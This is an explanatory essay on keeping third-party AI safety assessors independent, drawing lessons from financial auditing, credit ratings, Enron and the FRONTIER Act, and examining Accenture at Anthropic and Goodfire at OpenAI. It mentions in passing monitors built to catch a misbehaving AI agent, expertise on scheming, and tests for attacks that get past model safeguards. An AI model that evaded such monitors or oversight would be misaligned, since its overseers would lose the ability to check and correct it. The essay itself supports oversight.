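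Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be hard. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings, but it takes judgement to decide whether a company's case for release is convincing. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models. A biosecurity specialist cannot stand in for an expert on scheming, so random assignment only makes sense among teams with the same speciality. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year, because learning about a new client is expensive.

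### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies offer a closer test of whether it matters who pays the assessor. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and at different times they have charged the investors who buy bonds and the companies that issue them. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974, as Jiang and colleagues explain in a summary of their research.

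In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared ratings of the same bonds by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. While Standard & Poor's charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower credit quality.

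Using Moody's as a benchmark is a good way to rule out changes in the economy or in the bonds, since these would have affected both agencies. It cannot rule out something else changing at Standard & Poor's around 1974. The higher ratings may also have been better informed, because an agency working for the issuer can learn things that are not public. After the change, issuer-paid agencies did become better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. Inside information is probably most useful for risky bonds, so the finding about credit quality fits this explanation too, although the finding about fees fits favouritism better.

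Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from more recent ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one that rated the same companies, and found that the gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes an argument by critics that is close to DeAngelo's calculation. They argue that charging issuers distorts an agency's incentives to the extent that fear of damaging its reputation or being penalized by regulators fails to deter it.

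Charging the users of a rating shifts the conflict of interest to them rather than removing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the ratings. AI safety assessments have the same problem, since a business that has built its products on a model may willingly pay for an assessment but not want to hear that the model is dangerous.

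### Bias without intent

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows about the fault and decides whether to report it. But people can also come to believe what suits the side that hired them, and so fail to see a fault.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms on five cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

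The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client or fee, and they had unusual reasons to be strict. The consent form's title included the phrase "Auditor independence and bias", and all of the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues used members of the public and real money. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an agent to advise them on its value. The agents then gave the experimenters a private estimate and could earn a bonus if it fell within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Apparently, the agents couldn't set their clients' interests aside even when the bonus gave them a reason to.

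They also didn't realise how biased they were. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's result and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. This is only weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the experiment split 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, and the stakes were a few dollars. The result is better evidence that a flat fee doesn't make someone neutral. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and the bias appeared again, with no clear difference between agents who had chatted with their client and agents who had never met theirs.

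Safety assessors would probably be less biased than the agents, because the agents had first helped one side in a negotiation. An assessor who only reviews a company's case for release is more like the auditors in the first experiment, though helping to write the case would make the assessor more like the agents.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, in which professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Penalties are a poor remedy because they cannot deter people from a bias they are unaware of. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, were making up figures, presumably knew it, and largely stopped when their incentives changed. AI oversight could suffer from both problems. Back-checks and accuracy pay should discourage an assessor from skipping tests, but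 they will do less about an honest reviewer who gives the company the benefit of every doubt. Having a client other than the company may help that reviewer, because the other auditors' judgements shifted merely on reading who had hired them.

### Ways to choose and pay an AI assessor

AI companies and governments have several arrangements to choose from. Each leaves someone with a reason to prefer a particular result.

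| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company | The assessor wants the next contract |
| No fee, but free computing | The AI company, by granting access | Donors cover salaries, and the company supplies computing | The AI company, by ending access | The assessor needs continued access and must also satisfy its donors |
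| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies jointly | The fund, though a company may still refuse access | Companies may influence the fund or stop contributing |
| Licensed verifiers | The AI company, from a government list | The AI company | The AI company, while the government can revoke the licence | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |
| Government appointment | A public agency | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The agency | The agency may have political aims or past decisions to defend |
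| Insurer | The insurer, though the company chooses the insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer | The insurer cares about the claims it must pay, which may be a fraction of the harm |

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, though some decline it. It can be direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and OpenAI says that it never depends on the results. A company should have this rule, but it prevents only the crudest kind of influence. An assessor with a guaranteed fee can still be influenced by the hope of another contract, and so can a large firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly.

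An assessor that accepts free computing credits from a company but no money depends less on that company, because credits can't be used to pay salaries. But thorough tests of a capable model can require a lot of computing, so the company can limit how much the assessor finds by providing too few credits. The two sides should therefore agree on the amount before testing begins, and the assessor should report any test it had to cut short.

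A pooled fund would take the choice of assessor away from the individual company. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. An independent administrator would also help the companies comply with antitrust law, which can restrict agreements between competitors.

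At the spending levels used in the proposal, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. By comparison, Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. A fund of the proposed size could pay for regular outside testing but probably not for large teams inside every company.

The fund's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. A company that disliked an assessment could withhold next year's money, and the fund's managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. A company could also keep contributing but refuse to admit the assessor. In Gujarat, factories had to accept the auditor because the regulator backed the assignment. A fund would have similar backing only if companies had signed binding agreements or a law required them to cooperate.

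Government appointment would provide this backing, and it comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. An agency could keep a list of qualified assessors and assign one to each company, much as South Korea's regulators do with financial auditors for some companies. A levy could pay for the work, as long as the company had no say over the fee.

A government agency that chose the assessor would need enough expertise to tell a good one from a poor one, and it might not be neutral. A government that uses a company's models for defence, or wants its own AI industry to stay ahead, may prefer an assessor who raises few objections. A hostile government could use a harsh assessor to punish a company. Randomly assigning qualified teams would reduce both risks, and so would publishing the selection criteria.

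### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Licensing is a compromise in which the government approves assessors and each AI company hires one of them. Supporters call these assessors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has promoted model legislation. They want private verifiers because government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do and fixed technical rules soon go out of date. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the approach for its flexibility.

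The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, monitoring and other measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable. At least every six months, it would report its findings to the developer and to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

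The part of the bill on IVOs sets no rules about their fees or about replacing one IVO with another. But the bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own framework, and for that audit, payment may not depend on the results, and the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which could include similar limits.

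According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has six sponsors, three from each party. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act has critics on both sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry opposed the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft.

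AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the most important objection about independence. If developers select and pay their verifiers, a verifier with high standards may lose business to one that requires less. The essay notes that Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. With five verifiers to choose from, a company could informally ask each what it would require and then hire the least demanding.

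Supporters reply that verifiers could not lower the standard, because they would all have to apply the same public test. Fathom also points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work does not hold up. The FRONTIER Act allows revocation if models that an IVO has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer ignored them. This exception is sensible because it gives the verifier a reason to report problems in writing.

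The threat of losing its licence could give an assessor a strong reason to report faults. In the earlier example, an assessor has four clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. If reporting a fault loses it one client, it loses $2 million. If it covers up the fault and the government catches it and revokes its licence, it loses all four clients, or $8 million. Reporting the fault is then more profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is above one in four.

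Gujarat's old system gives reason to doubt that the chance would be that high. Its regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal because nobody routinely checked their figures. A lenient AI verifier would be even harder to catch. Catastrophes are rare, so its poor work could go unnoticed for years. The common standard is also vague, since the bill accepts mitigation if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard without either obviously breaking the rules.

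The bill also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But immunity removes one of the main penalties in DeAngelo's calculation, so deterrence depends more on the risk of losing the licence.

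The bill would allow but not require the Under Secretary to order extra assessments at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If these were done at random and by a different IVO, they would work much like Gujarat's back-checks. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would also report to Congress every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. But developers would still choose their verifier. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs would address competition on leniency much more directly.

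### Making insurers bear the risk

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire demanding assessors and charge unsafe developers more. Koivula and Tlaie describe a German precedent. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, a network of safety inspectors that now covers products from cars to medical devices.

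Boilers were easier to insure than frontier AI. There were many of them, and one explosion did not make the next more likely, so insurers could learn from past accidents and spread the losses. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, and argue that insurance would need strong liability law to work. An insurer has little to lose if courts do not hold the developer responsible for harm.

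Insurers also have limited capital. Suppose a policy covers losses of up to $1 billion, and a new safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected benefit to society is $50 million a year (0.05% of $100 billion), but the insurer saves only $500,000 (0.05% of $1 billion). It would not pay $5 million for an assessment that led to the safeguard, even though society would gain ten times that amount. Insurance therefore gives the right incentives for accidents whose losses an insurer can cover, but much weaker ones for the catastrophes that worry people most.

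Because developers would choose their insurer, insurers could also compete on leniency. An insurer that demands intrusive tests may lose customers to one that does not. But a careless insurer eventually pays claims, whereas a careless verifier under the FRONTIER Act might only lose its licence.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield originated the regulatory-markets idea, so both have a stake in this conclusion, but it is plausible. Verification and insurance are also compatible. A law could require insurance and let the insurer, not the developer, choose among licensed verifiers. The verifier's client would then lose money if the verifier missed something.

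### What a company can do now

An AI company could ask an outside body, without waiting for any of this, to choose its assessor from a list of qualified teams, and agree in advance to accept the choice. It could also commit to a fixed fee for a fixed period, high enough to pay for thorough tests, and fund a second team to repeat a random sample of the work. This would reproduce much of the Gujarat system at modest cost. The company could still abandon the arrangement after a bad report, but it would have to do so publicly if it had announced the terms beforehand.

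## Ruling out other business with the assessor

A fixed fee and an outside body to choose the assessor achieve little if the assessor also earns money from the AI company in other ways. Financial regulators had to deal with this problem after Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

For 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. Some of Andersen's advice concerned the deals that later brought Enron down, in which Enron kept debts and losses off its books by trading with partnerships that its own finance staff ran. In 2002, a committee of Enron's board led by William Powers reported that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on deals involving LJM and Chewco, the best known of these partnerships. Andersen also approved the accounts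 that depended on those deals. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and removed nearly $600 million of profit.

In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. Notes of the meeting mention that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass, a technical expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off its Enron work.

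None of this proves that consulting fees corrupted the audit. Andersen also had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect, and it might have been just as lenient if it had sold Enron nothing else. Lawmakers still responded by restricting what auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

### Lost income and self-review

Other business with a client can bias an assessor, who may fear losing the income from it. In the earlier example, silence was worth $2 million to the auditor, so at a 10% chance of exposure, only a penalty above $20 million would deter a cover-up. If the auditor also expects $8 million of profit from consulting for the same client, silence is worth $10 million, and at the same chance of exposure the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

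Self-review is a different problem, and it can arise even when the earlier work paid almost nothing. If an assessor designs a monitor to catch a misbehaving AI agent and has to judge a year later whether it works, a bad result would discredit the assessor's own design. The assessor may also miss a fault in good faith, having already overlooked it while designing the monitor.

These problems need different remedies. A cap on consulting fees limits the income at stake but would still allow a $50,000 design job that compromises the whole assessment. Banning the assessor from designing safeguards prevents self-review, but the assessor could still earn millions from unrelated advice, such as on office software.

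The US rules mostly aim to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, doing actuarial work for it or running its internal audit. The firm also can't act as the client's manager, recruiter, broker, investment adviser or lawyer, or provide expert services unrelated to the audit. Tax advice is allowed if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. In its 2003 rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission explained that auditors should not audit their own work, act as management or become advocates for the client.

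The European Union has applied stricter rules since 2016 to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of banned services also covers payroll, much tax work and advice on the client's financing. An auditor may not have designed the client's financial controls in the year before the audited period, either, because it would then be checking its own recent work. For the services that remain legal, the EU sets a cap:

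maximum yearly fees for other services = 70% × average yearly audit fee over the previous three years

If Enron had paid $25 million for its audit in each of the three previous years, the cap would have been $17.5 million, below the $27 million it paid for other work.

### Do consulting fees make audits worse?

In early 2001, US companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, analysed the first disclosures from 3,074 companies. Companies had larger discretionary accruals (profit attributed to managers' choices) when other services made up more of the auditor's fees. They were also more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can suggest that managers adjusted the figures. Share prices reacted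 slightly worse when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) disputed the result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* Using 3,170 companies from the same period, they first reproduced the link with accruals. Then they adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, because unusually profitable or unprofitable companies often have unusual accruals for reasons other than manipulation. They also separated accruals that raised profit from those that lowered it. After these changes, they found no significant link between non-audit fees and accruals that raised profit. A link remained only for accruals that lowered profit, which one would not expect if auditors were helping managers look successful. They also found no link between non-audit fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

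DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* Of these, 96 received a going-concern warning for the first time. If consulting income made auditors reluctant to issue warnings, companies that paid higher consulting fees should have received fewer of them. They did not, but with only 96 warnings in the sample, the study could have missed a modest effect.

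*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used a more detailed breakdown of fees to compare companies that had restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that had not. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal audit, both of which Congress had since banned, had no significant link with restatements. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services had fewer restatements, while those that paid more for other, unspecified services had more.

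These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Accruals are the weakest measure. Companies tend to hire consultants when they are growing, merging or in trouble, and their accruals are often unusual at those times no matter who audits them. The share of fees that goes to other services is also ambiguous because it rises when a client pays little for its audit. A cheap audit may be poor because the auditor did less work.

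Going-concern warnings test auditors when staying silent is riskiest for them. People notice if a distressed client fails soon after a clean opinion, so an auditor may be strict about warnings and lenient about everything else. In Aobdia's inspection data, the warnings were also linked to worse audits. Restatements performed best in both validation studies, so the results of Kinney and colleagues, which are based on restatements, deserve the most weight.

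None of the four studies assigned consulting work at random. All of them also measured fees the client had already paid, whereas DeAngelo's argument concerns future income. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, therefore looked at clients that bought much more from their auditor the following year. They found signs that audits of such clients were weaker in the period before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This suggests that an assessor hoping for a large contract may be less independent than one that already has a small one.

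On the whole, the evidence does not show that consulting usually damages audits, but it would not reveal rare disasters. If consulting ruined one audit in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 companies would contain about three such cases, too few to show up in an average. A few ruined audits among thousands of companies may be tolerable, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and one bad assessment among them could matter a great deal.

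Knowledge spillover could explain the result for tax services. A tax adviser sees unusual transactions early and learns how the client calculates the tax it owes, which the auditor has to check anyway. Prawitt and colleagues' finding about internal audit also fits this explanation. Selection may explain part of the tax result, since companies with careful finance departments might also prefer to buy tax advice from their auditor.

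An AI assessor could learn from other work too. A firm that installs a model in a hospital will see how staff get around the safeguards, which a laboratory test might never reveal. But the AI company can often give the assessor this knowledge without doing other business with it, by sharing incident reports and introducing it to customers.

### Accenture's position at Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. The two were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams and sales strategy. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment to date. The companies also planned joint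 products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a jointly funded centre for designing more.

Accenture also advertises a team of Claude experts available to its clients, and Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. The company that will test Anthropic's models is therefore a large customer of Anthropic, sells its technology and co-develops products built on it.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because, as Stanciuc reports, the pooled or government funding it considers better does not exist yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. This candour is welcome, and critics can later hold Anthropic to what it said.

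Accenture and Anthropic each plan to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity. This gives Accenture a further incentive to please its clients, because it presumably expects to earn the money back from later contracts, much like an auditor who bids low in the first year. Accenture can recover some of the money from other AI companies, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but those companies may also prefer an evaluator known for being easy to work with.

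Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem. Even if a government paid for every hour of the evaluation, Accenture would still profit from selling Claude. A fee cap like the EU's wouldn't address this either, because it applies only to what the client pays the auditor, and much of Accenture's income from Claude comes from third parties.

Suppose that Accenture has $500 million a year in revenue from projects built on Claude, at a profit margin of 10%. If a critical report led customers to postpone half of these projects for a year, Accenture would lose $25 million of profit, even if Anthropic cancelled nothing. These figures are invented, but any firm with a large Claude business could lose profit in this way.

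The US Securities and Exchange Commission already forbids financial auditors to have direct business relationships with their clients, apart from providing professional services or buying a client's products as an ordinary consumer. Ernst & Young broke this rule in the 1990s by auditing the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants installed PeopleSoft's products for customers and the two firms promoted their partnership. In 2004, in a case about the firm's independence rather than errors in PeopleSoft's accounts, a judge at the commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months.

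If the same rule applied to AI assessors, Accenture could probably buy Claude Code for its own developers on normal terms, but it could hardly run a joint sales practice with Anthropic while evaluating its models.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, called for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition. The signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which might compete with Accenture for this work, but also academics with no obvious stake in who gets it, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

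Accenture does have a commercial reason to find a model's faults before its clients do, because they will blame it if a model it recommended leaks their data or deletes their files. It can also sell other models. TechInformed reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic, so a delay to Claude might just move some of its business to ChatGPT. However, pressure from clients gives Accenture much more reason to look for ordinary failures than for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who are not its customers. The OpenAI partnership also creates a conflict of its own, because Accenture's evaluators may see Anthropic's unreleased models while their colleagues work closely with Anthropic's main rival.

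Separating the evaluators from the sales staff would help. Faculty, the Accenture unit leading the work, could have its own management, and its staff's pay and promotion could be independent of Claude sales. It should not assess safeguards in products that Accenture helped to design. In the experiment with lenders described earlier, such separation increased confidence in the auditor. But Faculty and the sales teams would still have the same owners, and outsiders could not easily check how well the separation works.

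Accenture is therefore a reasonable choice for work that others can verify, such as finding attacks that get past Claude's safeguards, but a poor one for judging whether Anthropic's overall case for releasing a model is convincing.

### Goodfire's position at OpenAI

Some assessors have a different commercial interest because they sell tools or advice to the company they assess. Under its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the startup Goodfire will embed researchers and use its own interpretability platform to examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

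Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the work, which gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The results are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish findings along the way. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire is mainly supplementing the developer's staff.

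That work is useful and may well make OpenAI's model safer. But it would be a problem if OpenAI then presented Goodfire's involvement as independent evidence that the model is safe. An organisation that helped to debug a training run would be reviewing its own work if it judged the resulting model.

Goodfire's platform creates a subtler problem, because any assessor that sells its own method has some reason to overstate what the method can do, even if it has no interest in pleasing OpenAI. Reporting that interpretability tools had found and fixed a dangerous tendency would be good advertising for Goodfire, while reporting that the tools could not tell whether the model was dangerous would be bad advertising, even though that might be the more important finding.

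The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's account of that reporting, the price under consideration was over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

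Refusing the offer is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the incentive remains because OpenAI could bid again. If Goodfire's owners saw even a 2% chance of a $5 billion sale, that chance would be worth $100 million to them, probably far more than any assessment fee.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, also has a financial tie to Goodfire, having invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake might make an assessor harsher rather than more lenient, and it might put OpenAI's secrets at risk. A small holding without voting rights or a board seat probably matters little, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about it.

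### Safeguards against conflicts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), published before the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes several ways to protect the independence of AI auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, so that a company could not shop around for easier ones. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, such as the pooled funds discussed earlier.

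An accreditation programme would certify auditors. A nonprofit body, modelled on the board that inspects US financial auditors, would hold them to account and could revoke their accreditation. Where no single organisation has all the expertise, auditors could subcontract or form consortia. A consortium could also limit conflicts of interest by giving a conflicted member only the tasks that its conflict does not affect.

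Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or hope to, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They gain if auditing grows, and perhaps if the rules suit organisations like theirs. The paper's summary of the safeguards does not include a list of services that auditors may not sell, although such a list is the main safeguard in US and European financial auditing. A list like this would have almost no effect on nonprofits that sell little else, but Accenture and Goodfire might be unable to do the work, depending on what it banned.

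Disclosure is the weakest of the safeguards when used alone. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Safety assessors may behave better because they have professional reputations to protect, but telling readers about a conflict still doesn't replace removing it.

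Disclosure also works only if the questions are good. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, on this point. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the AI company or a direct competitor. It therefore misses people who left the company last month, recently consulted for it or have a job offer from it.

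Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the safety documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. These examples show gaps in the checklist, but they don't show that the findings were biased. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required.

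Other fields have broader conflict-of-interest rules. The journal PNAS considers an author's competing interests from the previous 48 months. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they also count ties to the makers of competing products. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. This is a sensible model for AI, where experts are scarce, because a panel can use a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving that expert a vote.

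AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose an equity stake held by a competitor. But it does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the assessor, as long as the company under evaluation does not control it.

Personal ties also matter when one assessor checks another's work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was once a founding adviser to Transluce. A company that wanted Transluce to repeat a sample of METR's tests, like the back-checks in Gujarat, should take this tie into account, though it is unlikely to bias either organisation's view of OpenAI.

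OpenAI has adopted some of these safeguards. The protocols that OpenAI published for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Screening each tie

A company that wants a credible assessor can use these rules to screen any other business with that assessor. Someone outside the teams being assessed should do the screening, preferably a board committee, just as a board's audit committee approves tax advice from the company's financial auditor.

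1. List the ties. The assessor reports every financial, commercial and personal connection from the past four years, along with pending offers and negotiations. The list covers its parent company and sister companies, its major owners and donors, and everyone on the assessment team. It includes ties to the AI company's competitors. The AI company makes its own list of payments and contracts, and the committee compares the two.
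2. Ask what a harsh report would cost. The committee estimates how much the assessor, its owners or its staff would lose if the report delayed a release or put off customers. Income from third parties counts.
3. Look for self-review. The committee checks whether the assessor, or anyone on the team, designed, built or recommended what they will now examine.
4. Try to remove the conflict. The assessor might sell its shares, replace a team member or drop part of the work. Separate management can reduce a conflict inside a large firm but rarely removes it.
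5. Decide and publish. The committee sorts what is left into the categories below, and the assessor's report lists every tie that readers need to know about.

| Tie | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor buys the company's models at normal prices | Acceptable | Any customer could do the same, and the assessor can switch to another model |
| The assessor recommends fixes for the faults it finds | Acceptable | The company's own staff must design and build the fixes |
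| A team member worked or consulted for the company one to four years ago, on something else | Disclose | Old loyalties may remain |
| A competitor owns a small stake without any control | Disclose | The competitor must not receive confidential findings |
| The company and the assessor held acquisition talks that have ended | Disclose | The company could make another offer |
| The assessor uses a tool that it also sells | Disclose | Another team should test the main findings with a different method |
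| A team member left the company within the past year or is discussing a job there | Disqualifying for that person | The assessor can send someone else |
| The assessor or a team member helped to design the safeguard or train the model under review | Disqualifying for that part of the work | They would be judging themselves |
| The assessor sells the company's products to others or develops products with it | Disqualifying for judging the case for release | It may still run tests that an unconflicted team can repeat |
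| The assessor owns shares in the company | Disqualifying until it sells them | A harsh report would reduce the value of its own shares |
| The company or a competitor controls the assessor, or is negotiating to buy it | Disqualifying | The owner or future owner has a direct interest in the result |

The time limits are judgements, since no study has tested how long an assessor's loyalty to a former employer lasts. A small team may struggle to replace a disqualified specialist. The specialist can then explain the technology to colleagues and answer their questions, while someone else writes the conclusions.

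The committee should repeat the procedure whenever a tie between the developer and the assessor changes, and the contract should require both to report changes within days. For example, if OpenAI made Goodfire a new offer halfway through an assessment, Goodfire's researchers could hand over their data and finish the debugging work, but they should stop giving opinions on whether the model is safe.

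## Limiting dependence on a single client or funder

An assessor that sells an AI company only assessments can still depend too heavily on that company. If one client provides most of its income, the assessor may have to lay off staff or close when that client leaves. Accountants call this economic dependence, and their rules limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from a single client.

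### Why a large client can push an auditor either way

A large client gives its auditor a reason to be lenient, because the auditor wants to protect the fees and future profits it earns from that client. It also gives the auditor a reason to be strict, because if a large company's accounts turn out to be false, investors lose more money and sue for more, and the auditor gets more bad publicity. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, pointed out that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five largest audit firms.

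Fees usually grow more slowly than the companies that pay them, so with a very large client, an auditor can have more to fear from lawsuits than from losing the fees. Suppose a small client is worth $200,000 in future profit to an auditor, and a client 100 times its size is worth $2 million. If the auditor covers up a fault, there is a 1% chance that investors will discover it and win damages of $10 million in the small client's case or $1 billion in the large client's. The expected damages are $100,000 for the small client and $10 million for the large one, which is five times the profit from that client, so covering up is profitable only with the small client.

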